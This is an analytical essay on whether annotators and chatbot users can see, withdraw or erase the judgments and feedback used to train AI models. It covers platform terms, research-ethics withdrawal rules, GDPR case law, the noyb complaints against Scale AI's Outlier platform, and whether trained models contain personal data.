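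Withdrawing one volunteer's data from OpenAssistant would affect other volunteers' contributions. Its conversations are trees, in which one opening prompt can lead to several dozen replies, ratings and rankings by different people. If the person who wrote the prompt withdraws it, the replies lose the question they were answering. The dataset averages about 11 human-written messages per volunteer, but a small group wrote a large share of them, so losing one prolific member's messages could leave many gaps.

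Publishing the data from the public consultations also makes withdrawal difficult. Huang and colleagues anonymised the votes they published, which protects the participants but removes the link needed to find and delete one person's votes. OpenAI could delete a participant's answers from its own copy of its 2025 consultation data, but not from copies others have downloaded.

### Feedback from users

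Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms let people on personal Claude plans choose whether the company may train on their chats. If they agree, Anthropic may keep the chats for up to five years. Users can later switch the setting off to keep new chats out of training, or delete a chat to keep it out of future training runs, but neither step changes models already trained on their chats.

Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down counts as a separate permission. Anthropic's terms allow it to store the whole conversation around the click for up to five years and to train on it, even if the user has switched training off. OpenAI's help pages in 2025 set out the same rule for ChatGPT. If a man opts out of training, has a forty-message conversation about his divorce, and then gives a thumbs-up to a letter to his lawyer, he has allowed the company to store and train on all forty messages, though he probably thinks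 he rated only the letter.

Anthropic says it separates feedback from the user's account before using it. As with the published votes, this protects the user's privacy but makes the feedback hard to find later. The company reports a similar difficulty with personal data it collects incidentally, for example from public websites. Because it does not link this data to individuals, its ability to find what relates to someone who asks for erasure is limited. It invites people to send screenshots of answers that contain their data. This helps someone whose address appears in an answer, but not someone who wants a thumbs-up removed, because a thumbs-up changes how a model responds without appearing in its answers.

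| Arrangement | Who owns the judgments | Permitted uses | Withdrawal, and until when | Models already trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | The client, from the moment of performance | Whatever the client chooses; Amazon may also use the work for machine learning | The worker keeps no rights in the work once she has done the task | The client keeps them |
| Outlier, as described by Martisiute and Scale AI | Outlier | Whatever Outlier chooses, including sharing with customers | Deletion or objection where local law grants it | No promise to change them |
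| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | Participants' words are under an open licence | Research and AI development, with credit | By request to the researchers; in practice, before publication | Unchanged |
| OpenAssistant, by Kilcher and colleagues | Messages are under an open licence | Any use, including commercial | Moderators can leave messages out of later exports | Unchanged |
| Huang and colleagues' consultation | Released to the public | Writing a model's principles; research | In practice, before anonymisation | Unchanged |
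| Feedback on Claude | Users own what they write; Anthropic has permission to use it | Research and training | Difficult once feedback is separated from the account | Unchanged |
| Feedback on ChatGPT | Users own what they write; OpenAI has permission to use it | Training | Opting out does not cover chats the user has rated | Unchanged |

None of these arrangements provides for changing a finished model. They differ more in whether contributors can keep their records out of the next model.

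### The research model of withdrawal

In research ethics, participants can stop future use of their data, but completed analyses remain valid. This is a compromise between giving up data permanently and being able to withdraw it completely. If withdrawal also undid completed analyses, a published average would change whenever someone left, and doctors or other researchers who had relied on it would have to start again.

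Institutions differ in what they do with the data of participants who withdraw. In a notice for a group of its studies, the University of Cambridge tells participants that it will keep the information it already has, because the research must be reliable. The University of Edinburgh helpfully gives participants a date in one consent form, promising to delete the data of anyone who withdraws by 10 December 2025. After that date the researchers may be unable to remove anonymised data from public repositories, though they will still delete personal data from their own records. PRISM and OpenAssistant face the same practical limit on removing data that is already public.

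Biobanks offer finer choices about withdrawal. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about half a million volunteers, has three levels. Under "no further contact", it stops writing to the volunteer but continues to use her samples and follow her medical records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting new data from her records but keeps what it has. Under "no further use", it destroys her samples as far as it can and stops supplying her data to researchers, but it cannot remove her data from analyses they have already finished.

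AI developers already offer rough equivalents. Switching off the training setting in Claude resembles "no further access", since it stops new chats from being collected for training. Deleting an old chat is closer to "no further use". For the annotator, "no further use" would mean that the developer keeps its current reward model but leaves her 2,000 comparisons out of the training data for the next one.

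What counts as a finished analysis is less clear when the product is a model. A developer can say that the training run was the analysis and the weights are its result, so answering a user's question is like a doctor applying a published finding. A contributor can reply that a published finding is fixed, whereas a model writes new answers every day and the developer charges for them. The developer's analogy seems better for one comparison among 200,000, which affects the weights much as one patient affects an average. It is weaker for the only annotator who reads Basque, or for someone who donated testimony and whose story the model might repeat. In both cases the analogy covers only the existing model. Training another model on the stored comparisons is a new use, and under the biobank rule a withdrawal would stop it.

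Institutions also disagree about whether annotators are research subjects at all. The Common Rule, which governs research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, first released in 2022, Kaushik, Lipton and London found that some institutions treat all machine learning crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) as subjects and others almost none, and that few papers mention ethics review. They argue that a worker's status depends on whom the data and the analysis are about. An annotator who picks the clearer of two recipes supplies information about the recipes, whereas PRISM's participants supplied information about themselves when they described their religion and core beliefs.

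The same records can be treated as ordinary work or as research on the people who produced them. Ghafouri and colleagues studied how often annotators contradict themselves, using scores that other teams had collected. Kaushik, Lipton and London warn that this creates a loophole. One team can collect judgments as ordinary work and a second team can study the people who made them without interacting with them, so that neither project counts as research on human subjects. Comparisons on abortion or euthanasia reveal enough about the annotator to justify research-style protection, whether the project calls her a worker or a participant. But the Common Rule does not cover most commercial training, and Mechanical Turk's agreement classes workers as independent contractors, with no sick leave and no compensation for injury. Many annotators therefore have neither a research participant's right to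 withdraw nor an employee's protections.

### Whether anyone can consent to AI training

Extending research-style consent to every annotator would not help much if consent to AI training is impossible. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) comes close to that conclusion for three reasons. The first is the scope problem. A voice actor may agree to a speech system for audiobooks, but the trained model could also imitate her endorsing a politician, and nobody could list for her everything it might say. The second is the temporality problem. Her recordings influence the model after she withdraws, the developer keeps adapting the model, and its outputs may become training data for others, so each new use is further removed from what she agreed to. The third is the autonomy trap. By consenting, people may help build systems that later imitate them or narrow their choices, as when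 a lender's algorithm trained on their financial history classes them as a poor risk. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that developers and regulators should carry more of the burden that consent now puts on individuals.

Their examples are mostly voices, faces and personal profiles, and the argument is somewhat weaker for preference data. A model trained on an annotator's comparisons does not speak in her voice, so the autonomy trap hardly applies to her, though it could apply to a testimony donor. The scope problem also seems to assume too strict a standard for consent. Contributors need to know the kinds of use their data will have, but not every output. Similarly, a woman who writes exercises for a school textbook cannot foresee every lesson that will use them, yet she knows well enough what she is agreeing to. She would have a complaint if the publisher sold the exercises for interrogation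 training.

Under a narrower form of consent, an annotator might permit only certain kinds of use and let the permission lapse after two years unless she renews it. Pistilli and Trevelin mention some precedents. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has signed agreements with two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out and have some say over how the companies use their voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin doubt how well these agreements protect actors. They also praise Apple's tools for health research, where users decide which data to share, with whom and for what purpose, and cite Custers, who proposed expiry dates for consent in 2016.

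A time limit on consent works well for records but poorly for models because, as Pistilli and Trevelin rightly argue, the data's influence continues after the consent ends. Suppose the annotator gives a two-year permission in January 2027. The developer could use her comparisons in a training run in December 2028 and keep the resulting model in service until 2030, after the permission has lapsed. It could promise to retire the model sooner, but by then a successor may have learned from the model's outputs, just as GPT-6 Astra learned from earlier OpenAI models.

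Permanent consent can still be valid if the person giving it knows beforehand that it is permanent. Edinburgh's form includes such a warning about data that researchers may be unable to delete after the deadline. A developer could likewise tell annotators that it can stop using their records but will not remove them from models it has already trained. Current platform terms do not meet this standard. Workers on Mechanical Turk learn that they are giving up ownership permanently, but the agreement does not require requesters to tell them what kind of model their judgments will train.

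### The reluctant data contributor

Interviews by Ajmani and colleagues suggest that when this information is missing, people may contribute data to AI training that they would otherwise withdraw. The team interviewed 12 people by video, three each of researchers, developers, activists and data workers, for about an hour and paid them $25 each. They created a composite figure from the interviews, the "reluctant data contributor", who would take her data out of AI training if she knew about it and had the choice.

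Some of the reluctant contributors knew how their work was being used but could not prevent it. Sabrina (all the names are pseudonyms) is a volunteer moderator on a platform whose content trains language models. Her only choices were to leave a community she cares about or accept that her work trains them. Others did not know what they were agreeing to when they started. Fiona took a paid job as a content moderator after the company told her the work might be slightly challenging and showed her samples. She then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country, and nobody had told her that her decisions were training an AI system. Katie, who used to label data on Mechanical Turk, was tagging photographs of border crossings when she began to wonder what they were for. She stopped, and later campaigned for data rights.

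Falen, a mental-health specialist who labels therapy sessions for an AI company, had a much better experience. She knows what the system is for, and if a session is too distressing, she can refuse it and receive another. She was glad to be training the model.

Interviews with twelve people, recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, cannot show how common reluctance is. Most of the interviewees also did not compare model answers for a living. None was reluctant to take part in research studies, where someone had asked them first. They objected to the use of their data and data work for training. This fits the case for narrower consent, although people who volunteer for an interview are presumably more comfortable with research than most.

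Katie, one of the workers interviewed, said that consent documents for some Mechanical Turk tasks are very long and that most workers skip them because reading takes time they could spend earning. Adding a page of permitted uses and expiry dates to each task would probably make this worse. She wants short documents that state how the data will be used. Before she began tagging photographs, she needed only two lines naming the client and the purpose.

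## Whether a judgment is personal data and who can ask to see it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may entitle a worker to demand the client's name and the purpose of a task, even if the platform's terms mention neither. The rights it gives people over their personal data do not depend on who owns the data, so a contract that makes her judgments the client's property does not remove them. But they cover only personal data, so she must first show that a record such as "preferred answer A to answer B" counts as personal data about her.

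### When an opinion relates to its author

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A stored comparison is clearly information, but it is harder to determine whether it relates to the annotator and whether someone can identify her from it.

The leading case on whether a judgment is personal data is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent some documents but withheld his exam script, which it did not consider personal data. The Court ruled that such a script is personal data. It held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it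 to that person. An exam script meets all three criteria because its content shows the candidate's knowledge and judgment, the institute collects it to assess the candidate, and the result can affect the candidate's career.

An annotator's comparisons resemble exam answers when a platform uses them to check her work. If the platform measures how often she agrees with other annotators and stops offering her tasks when the figure drops, her choices determine whether she keeps earning. If nobody grades her, a developer could argue that it wants to learn about the two answers she compared, not about her. *Nowak* gives this argument some support, since the Court contrasted exams with representative surveys, which are meant to gather information independent of any one participant. OpenAI's public consultation looks rather like such a survey.

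A later ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EDPS v SRB* (2025), makes that argument much harder to sustain. The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) recounts that the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, let former shareholders and creditors comment on its initial decision about compensation. The Board passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, found that the Board had not given people the information it owed them. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court held that personal opinions necessarily relate to individuals. An annotator who gives her opinion should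 therefore not have to prove that anyone meant to study or grade her.

The Court was applying a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation defines personal data exactly as the GDPR does. It is less certain which judgments count as opinions. The view that a chatbot should not discourage abortion is clearly an opinion. Marking a wrong sum as wrong is closer to applying a rule, and a developer could argue that it expresses nothing personal. Most preference data lies between these examples. An annotator who prefers one recipe to another is still giving her own assessment, even if she cares little about it, so her choice is probably covered.

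### The same record at the platform and at the lab

In *Nowak*, the identification number on the script made the candidate identifiable because the institute could match it to his name, even though the examiner marking the script could not. An annotation platform can likewise match an annotator's work to a name, since it has to know whom to pay. Its copy of the annotator's 2,000 comparisons is therefore almost certainly personal data.

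A lab that buys the judgments may be in Deloitte's position. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and someone keeps the link between code and person separately. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that such data may or may not be personal data for a third party, depending on whether that party can reasonably identify the people concerned. A lab that receives 200,000 comparisons under random codes, with no realistic way to obtain the platform's list of names, may hold no personal data, even though the platform's copy of the same rows remains personal data.

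People can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. A lab might have a contractual right to ask the platform who produced a suspicious batch. The data itself can also be enough to identify someone. If only one annotator reads Basque, a few public profiles may be enough to find her, and anyone who knew an annotator could recognize her from an explanation that mentions a miscarriage, a town and a date. Ordinary chatbot users are even easier to identify, because the developer holds both the thumbs-up and the account it came from until it separates them.

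Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the Court judges the duty to tell people who will receive their data from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection. By the same reasoning, a platform that plans to sell comparisons must tell annotators so when it collects them, even if the lab that buys them cannot identify anyone and so holds no personal data. But the GDPR lets the notice describe recipients by category, so it may say "AI developers" without naming one.

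The annotator could also argue that the lab shares responsibility for the platform's copy. Like a controller, a lab that writes the labelling instructions and decides what the comparisons are for seems to decide much of why and how the platform processes them. In a 2018 ruling on Facebook fan pages, the Court of Justice accepted that an organisation can be a joint controller of personal data it has no access to. If courts applied that reasoning to preference data, which is uncertain, she could take her request to the lab as well as the platform. The argument is stronger against a lab that gives detailed instructions and receives regular batches than against one that buys a finished dataset.

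### When a controller cannot tell whose record it is

Article 11 of the GDPR covers controllers that hold personal data but cannot identify the person behind it. If a company's purpose does not require it to know who someone is, it need not keep or collect identifying details just to answer requests. If it can show that it cannot identify the person asking, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access, correction and erasure, do not apply unless she supplies extra information that lets the company find her records.

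To use this exception, an annotator could ask the platform for her worker code and the numbers of the tasks she completed, then give them to the lab so that it can find her rows. The man who gave a thumbs-up to a letter about his divorce might quote a distinctive sentence from it. Either method could fail if the company has removed the code or deleted the text. If the records were never personal data for the lab, it may also argue that the GDPR does not oblige it to search for them.

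Under Article 11, a developer can therefore benefit from cutting the link between contributors and their judgments. This is often good for privacy, since a thief who steals the records learns less. But a contributor can later see or withdraw her judgments only if some link remains. A developer could give each contributor a random receipt code and store her records under that code instead of her name. She could present the code later, and nobody else would need to know whose it was. This would suit participants in a public consultation, who have no continuing account with the developer.

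### Judgments that reveal beliefs

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to several kinds of personal data, including data that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. A company may process such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. For example, the person may have given explicit consent or made the information public, or a law may permit its use for research with safeguards. Neither a contract with the worker nor the company's legitimate interest is enough.

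Some moral judgments reveal a belief. An annotator who explains her choice by writing that life begins at conception has told the platform something about her religion or philosophy. PRISM's participants described their religion directly. A choice between two answers about abortion, without an explanation, reveals much less, since the annotator may have preferred the kinder tone.

Many such choices together can reveal a good deal, though. Suppose that one annotator in five holds a particular religious view, and that those who hold it pick the more disapproving answer about abortion 70 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for everyone else. One disapproving choice raises the probability that an annotator holds the view from 20 per cent to about 30. If she picks the disapproving answer in 14 of 20 comparisons, the probability rises to about 91 per cent, assuming that her choices are linked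 only by whether she holds the view. Twenty comparisons on the clarity of recipes would not reveal her religious views. So whether Article 9 applies depends on a project's subject and on whether the platform stores each person's choices together.

The Court of Justice reads the article broadly, and held in a 2023 ruling on Meta that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. The inclusion of incorrect information matters because Ghafouri and colleagues found that some recorded judgments do not reflect any settled view. An annotator who clicked carelessly through 20 questions on euthanasia could appear to hold a belief she does not, and someone who saw the records could treat her as if she did.

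If comparisons on Outlier revealed workers' religious beliefs, Scale AI would need one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. The legal grounds in its privacy policy, which do not include consent, would not be sufficient. Explicit consent is the most obvious exception, but it must be freely given, which is doubtful when refusing means losing the work. A platform could reduce the problem by letting annotators skip moral topics without penalty. The GDPR does not define "philosophical belief", so courts would have to decide whether the term covers, say, a settled view on eating meat.

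### What an access request can obtain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask a controller whether it holds personal data about her and, if so, obtain a copy. She can also ask what the data is for, where it came from, how long the controller will keep it and who has received it. The controller normally has one month to reply, or three in complex cases.

In practice, the other rights depend on access. The annotator cannot correct a record she has never seen, or send an objection or erasure request to a lab whose name she does not know. An access request could give her that name. In a 2023 ruling on the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a person who asks who received her data is normally entitled to the recipients' actual names, not just the categories they belong to. If the Court's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* extends to access requests, the names should include labs that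 cannot identify her. Katie, the former Mechanical Turk worker, wanted something close to this before she tagged photographs of border crossings. The platform may reply that its clients' identities are trade secrets, which the GDPR protects to some extent.

An annotator may also have trouble getting a useful copy of her judgments. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a press release on the ruling, says that exam questions are not as such the candidate's personal data. The prompts and model outputs she judged are probably not her personal data either. But a list reading "A, B, B, A" would mean nothing without them, and the GDPR requires a company to reply in an intelligible form. She therefore has a good argument for getting at least enough of each prompt to understand what she chose.

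The same press release shows that the right of correction would do little for someone who has changed her mind. A candidate cannot use it to replace wrong answers with right ones, because the script accurately records what he wrote. He could use it if the institute had mistakenly credited him with someone else's answers. A pharmacist who approved a dose and later learned that it was dangerous could not use the right to change her judgment, because the record correctly states what she thought at the time. If developers want to let contributors revise their judgments, they will have to offer more than this right requires. But the pharmacist can at least use an access request to find out whether the old judgment is still in the file, and warn the developer if it is.

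Article 15 does not clearly entitle her to a list of the models trained on her comparisons. A platform could probably satisfy the requirement to state its purpose by saying "training AI models". The broader right to be informed about particular models and their successors therefore goes beyond what the GDPR plainly gives her.

### The complaints against Scale AI

A current dispute will test how useful the right of access is to annotators. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI. According to its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, who write prompts, rank answers and do similar tasks. The announcement lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government as Scale customers.

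Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that noyb filed two complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, each on behalf of an individual worker. When a company has a main base in the EU, the regulator there usually leads the case. According to the complaints, Scale has no such base, so each worker complained in their own country. The four authorities could in principle reach different conclusions about the same platform.

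Much of the dispute concerns trackers, tools that record what people do on a website. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers followed workers and recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that someone could use the recordings to reconstruct a video of a whole work session. Rijo adds that noyb accuses Outlier of letting companies such as LinkedIn and Facebook receive data about workers while they are on the job. Noyb also objects to repeated identity checks that required workers to submit identity documents and videos of their faces.

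The complaints' allegation closest to continuing rights is that Outlier never replied to four workers who requested their data between December 2025 and May 2026. Even the latest request was about five months old when noyb filed, well beyond the three-month maximum for a reply. If the allegation is true, these workers could not begin to exercise any other right over their data.

Noyb wants the regulators to investigate, consider fines and examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Scale told Reuters on 28 October that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said that it discloses its data practices and requires consent, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure accurate pay. These are reasonable aims for a platform that pays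 people it never meets, but they do not explain why an advertising network would need data from a work session.

Scale's documents also complicate its appeal to consent. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, describes an August 2026 notice about a tool that captures workers' screens roughly once a minute on some projects. In the notice, Scale says it relies on its legitimate interests, not on consent under the GDPR. Workers may refuse, but then cannot do paid sessions on those projects. The notice does not settle the legal basis for the disputed trackers, which are separate from this tool.

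Popular AI also reports that Scale says it does not use contributors' personal data to train customers' models. Scale presumably means names, documents and activity logs. But if a ranking is an annotator's opinion and Scale can link it to her, the ranking is personal data too, and customers buy rankings to train models. The complaints are mainly about how a platform monitors its workers, not what happens to their judgments, so even a complete victory would give annotators little control over a model. By early November 2026, no regulator had ruled on the complaints.

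### What five content moderators obtained

Workers outside Europe have used the right of access with some success. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five people in Kenya and Nigeria request their data from former employers. Three had worked for Teleperformance, an outsourcing company based in Paris, and two for Sama, a data-work company based in San Francisco with offices in the Netherlands. The workers took part as co-researchers, and several co-wrote the paper.

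Each worker first listed the data they remembered the employer collecting. With legal help from PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organisation, the workers then asked whether the company held data about them and followed up with more detailed requests. When a company withheld something, they sent up to three reminders, the last of which invoked their fundamental rights. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

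Three workers obtained their employment contracts, and a fourth obtained an appointment letter setting out the conditions of the job. The two from Sama also received non-disclosure agreements that the company had not given them when it hired them. Teleperformance had hired one worker as a Swahili customer representative, although the job included content moderation and training others. Sama had renewed one contract for a single week. Its non-disclosure agreements treated employee information as confidential and remained binding for five years after a worker left, which could deter former workers from discussing their conditions even with each other.

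Both companies first said that Kenyan law applied and the GDPR did not. Teleperformance used a web form with fixed options and sent one worker a broken link. It offered payslips through a site, but two of the three former workers no longer had passwords for it. One Sama worker received a non-disclosure agreement that was missing a page containing eight of its 17 clauses. That worker received the full document only after asking again, and was the only worker for whom repeated follow-ups produced more information.

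Tighanimine and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and do not claim that the five workers represent the industry. All five had already spoken publicly about their work and had expert support, which most annotators lack. The companies' partial replies also do not prove that the GDPR covers every worker in Kenya whose employer has a European office, because the companies may have replied to avoid a dispute and no court decided the question. Most importantly for contributors, the workers recovered contracts, payslips and performance records, but not the moderation decisions they had made. An annotator could use the same method to request the comparisons she made, but the study does not show whether a company would provide them.

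### Enforcement and the Platform Work Directive

Weak enforcement is also a problem in the EU. *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025) draws on reports by legal experts in ten member states and identifies few cases in which workers had used the regulation effectively. Most decisions concerned familiar matters such as video cameras, work email and unanswered access requests. The paper also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of employers said their algorithmic management systems processed no personal data about workers, which Gaudio and Nogarede consider very unlikely. A company that does not recognise its records as personal data is unlikely to search them when an annotator asks.

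The Platform Work Directive, an EU law adopted in 2024, gives people who find work through digital platforms more protection than the GDPR does. Gaudio and Nogarede describe its rules on algorithmic management as the EU's first data protection safeguards written specifically for the workplace, and stress that the rules give rights to workers' representatives as well as to individuals. Platforms must explain the automated systems they use to monitor workers or make decisions about them, and may not use such systems to infer a worker's political opinions or religious and philosophical beliefs. The directive covers work performed in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so it should cover an annotator in Madrid who works for an American company.

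That ban would stop the platform from using an annotator's choices between answers about abortion to build an automated profile of her beliefs. It would not stop a lab from training a model on the same choices, because the directive regulates how platforms manage people, not what their clients do with the finished work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in early December what the annotator in Madrid could demand from her platform under these rules depended on whether Spain had passed the necessary law.

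## What withdrawal and erasure reach once a model is trained

Suppose the annotator in Madrid gets her 2,000 comparisons through an access request and then wants companies to stop using them. By then the platform has sold the comparisons to a lab, which has trained a reward model and a policy model on all 200,000. What she can demand depends partly on the legal basis each company relied on and partly on whether a trained model contains any data about her.

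### How the legal basis determines the way out

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for processing personal data. The three that matter most for preference data are the person's consent, a contract with her, and the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party. The company chooses the basis and must tell her which one it uses.

If the lab relies on a contributor's consent to use her data, Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets her withdraw it at any time without giving a reason, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make the lab's earlier use of her data under that consent unlawful. If she withdraws in June, the lab must stop using her records, but the training run it finished in March remains lawful.

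A company that relies on legitimate interest does not need the contributor's permission, but it must pass a three-step test. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the contributor's own interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this test to AI. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators.

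Article 21 then lets her object for reasons connected with her particular situation. The lab must stop using her data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override hers. An annotator might learn, for example, that the lab's models serve an army fighting in the region her family comes from. That reason qualifies, but a general dislike of the lab probably does not. The lab would find it hard to show a compelling need for one per cent of its comparisons in the next training run. It would have a better case for keeping a model it has already trained at great expense.

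When the platform relies on its contract with her, she can stop working for it, but she cannot withdraw consent or object to processing that the contract requires. This basis is narrow, because the Court of Justice held in its 2023 ruling on Meta that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract with the person concerned. The platform needs her comparisons to check her work, deliver it and pay her. The lab has no contract with her, so it presumably relies on legitimate interest, and she could object to the lab's processing even if she cannot object to the platform's. Scale AI's policy for Outlier names both contract and legitimate interest, so a worker there would first have to ask which basis covers which use.

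An annotator can more easily withdraw comparisons that reveal her religious or philosophical beliefs, because a company will usually need her explicit consent to use them under Article 9 of the GDPR, and she can withdraw that consent. Withdrawal may therefore be easier for someone who judged answers about abortion than for someone who judged recipes.

### The grounds for erasure

Stopping further use and deleting the data are separate steps. Article 17 gives a right to erasure on any of six grounds. A person can demand deletion if she has withdrawn her consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data, or if she has successfully objected to its use. The company must also delete data it no longer needs for the purpose it was collected for, data it processed unlawfully, data another law requires it to delete, and data it collected from a child through an online service.

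An annotator whose platform processes her data under a contract would mostly have to argue that the platform no longer needs the data. Once the platform has paid her and the time for disputes has passed, it has little reason to keep a record of her choices. The lab can reply that it will need those choices to train its next reward model, which could delay deletion for years.

Unlawful processing is a stronger ground where it applies. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, gives the example of someone who points out that a training set contains sensitive data about her that no exception allowed the company to use. An annotator could make the same argument if her explanations revealed her religion and nobody had asked for her explicit consent.

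Erasure duties also extend to data shared with other companies. Article 19 requires the platform to tell each recipient about a deletion unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 17(2) requires a company that has published the data to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it. The CNIL suggests logging downloads and adding a clause to the dataset's licence that requires reusers to honour later deletions. PRISM's and OpenAssistant's open licences could have included such a clause. But a lab that cannot identify the annotator may hold no personal data, so it could receive the platform's message and do nothing.

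Article 17(3)(d) makes an exception for scientific research and statistics. An organisation with safeguards such as pseudonymisation may refuse to delete data if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Academic projects like PRISM are well placed to use the exception. A commercial lab might try to use it too, because the GDPR's preamble describes research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

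The lab would still have to show serious impairment, which is difficult when 198,000 comparisons remain. But if the annotator is the only one who reads Basque, deleting her work could end the Basque part of the study. The exception is therefore most likely to block erasure requests from the contributors whose judgments matter most to the study.

### The dispute over whether weights hold personal data

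These rights apply to a model only if it contains personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's privacy regulator (HmbBfDI), argues that language models contain none. A model splits text into fragments before processing it, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts numbers that determine how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. No fragment or number refers to a particular Mia Müller, whereas a vehicle's identification number leads to its owner.

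Researchers have made models repeat passages from their training data, but the HmbBfDI doubts that this proves storage in the legal sense. Such attacks take expertise and money, usually require the original data for comparison, and may be illegal in Germany. EU law considers only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. The HmbBfDI's paper concludes that people have rights over the training data and over what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, but not over the model itself. It also concludes that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

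Five months later the EDPB rejected the general claim. It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the numbers look nothing like the original text. Regulators should therefore examine each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

1. that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model;
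2. that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

The EDPB seems right about text that a model can repeat. If a chatbot supplies a woman's address whenever someone types her name, it hardly matters that the model stores the address as relationships between fragments, since a text file also consists of numbers that mean nothing individually. One recoverable address is enough to harm someone, even though, as the HmbBfDI points out, no key restores a model's whole training set the way a key restores an encrypted file. In November 2025, a Munich court took a similar view in copyright law when it held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

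Germany's federal regulator does not share Hamburg's view either. When it opened a consultation on the subject, the BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, in which whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that retrieves it in a given application. This keeps Hamburg's sensible point about effort without exempting every model in advance.

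The EDPB's opinion does not bind the courts. Velli (2025) observes in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* that the opinion was the Board's first position on AI addressed to all the national regulators, who must take the utmost account of it. In practice, a developer in the EU should expect to have to prove that its model is anonymous.

### Applying the test to a reward model

Most of this debate concerns names, addresses and passages of text. A reward model returns only a score, so it cannot output what an annotator wrote.

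Suppose a lab employee submits a pair of recipes that the annotator once judged, and the model scores her choice higher. This reveals almost nothing about her, because a model trained without her comparisons would probably have scored the same recipe higher. The employee might also notice that the model is unusually confident about this pair, which can show that the pair was in the training data. Testing for this is called a membership inference attack, and even a successful one would reveal only that somebody had judged the pair. For an annotator whose views resemble everyone else's, both likelihoods in the EDPB's test therefore look insignificant.

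The result could be different for the only annotator who reads Basque, since the model's scores in that language mostly reflect her judgments. Someone who knows who she is could have the model score pairs of answers about abortion or assisted dying and infer her views from the scores. Those inferences could count as information about her even if they are wrong.

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) describes a similar risk for a network trained to recognise household appliances from homes' energy use. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the network may recognise it more confidently in those homes than in other homes that have it, and so reveal whose data it learned from. The CNIL treats rare records, fine-tuning on personal data and many parameters relative to the data as warning signs that call for testing. A reward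 model with eight billion parameters and 200,000 comparisons has 40,000 parameters per comparison. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the risk, since the parameters also hold what the model learned earlier from ordinary text.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) and the EDPB disagree about how much membership inference proves. The HmbBfDI says it shows only that a developer probably used certain data, not that the model stores them. The EDPB includes it among the attacks that a model claimed to be anonymous should withstand. The HmbBfDI's distinction is reasonable for the recipe pair, where the attack identifies a record but not a person. The distinction does not help with the annotator who reads Basque, because the scores themselves reveal her leanings.

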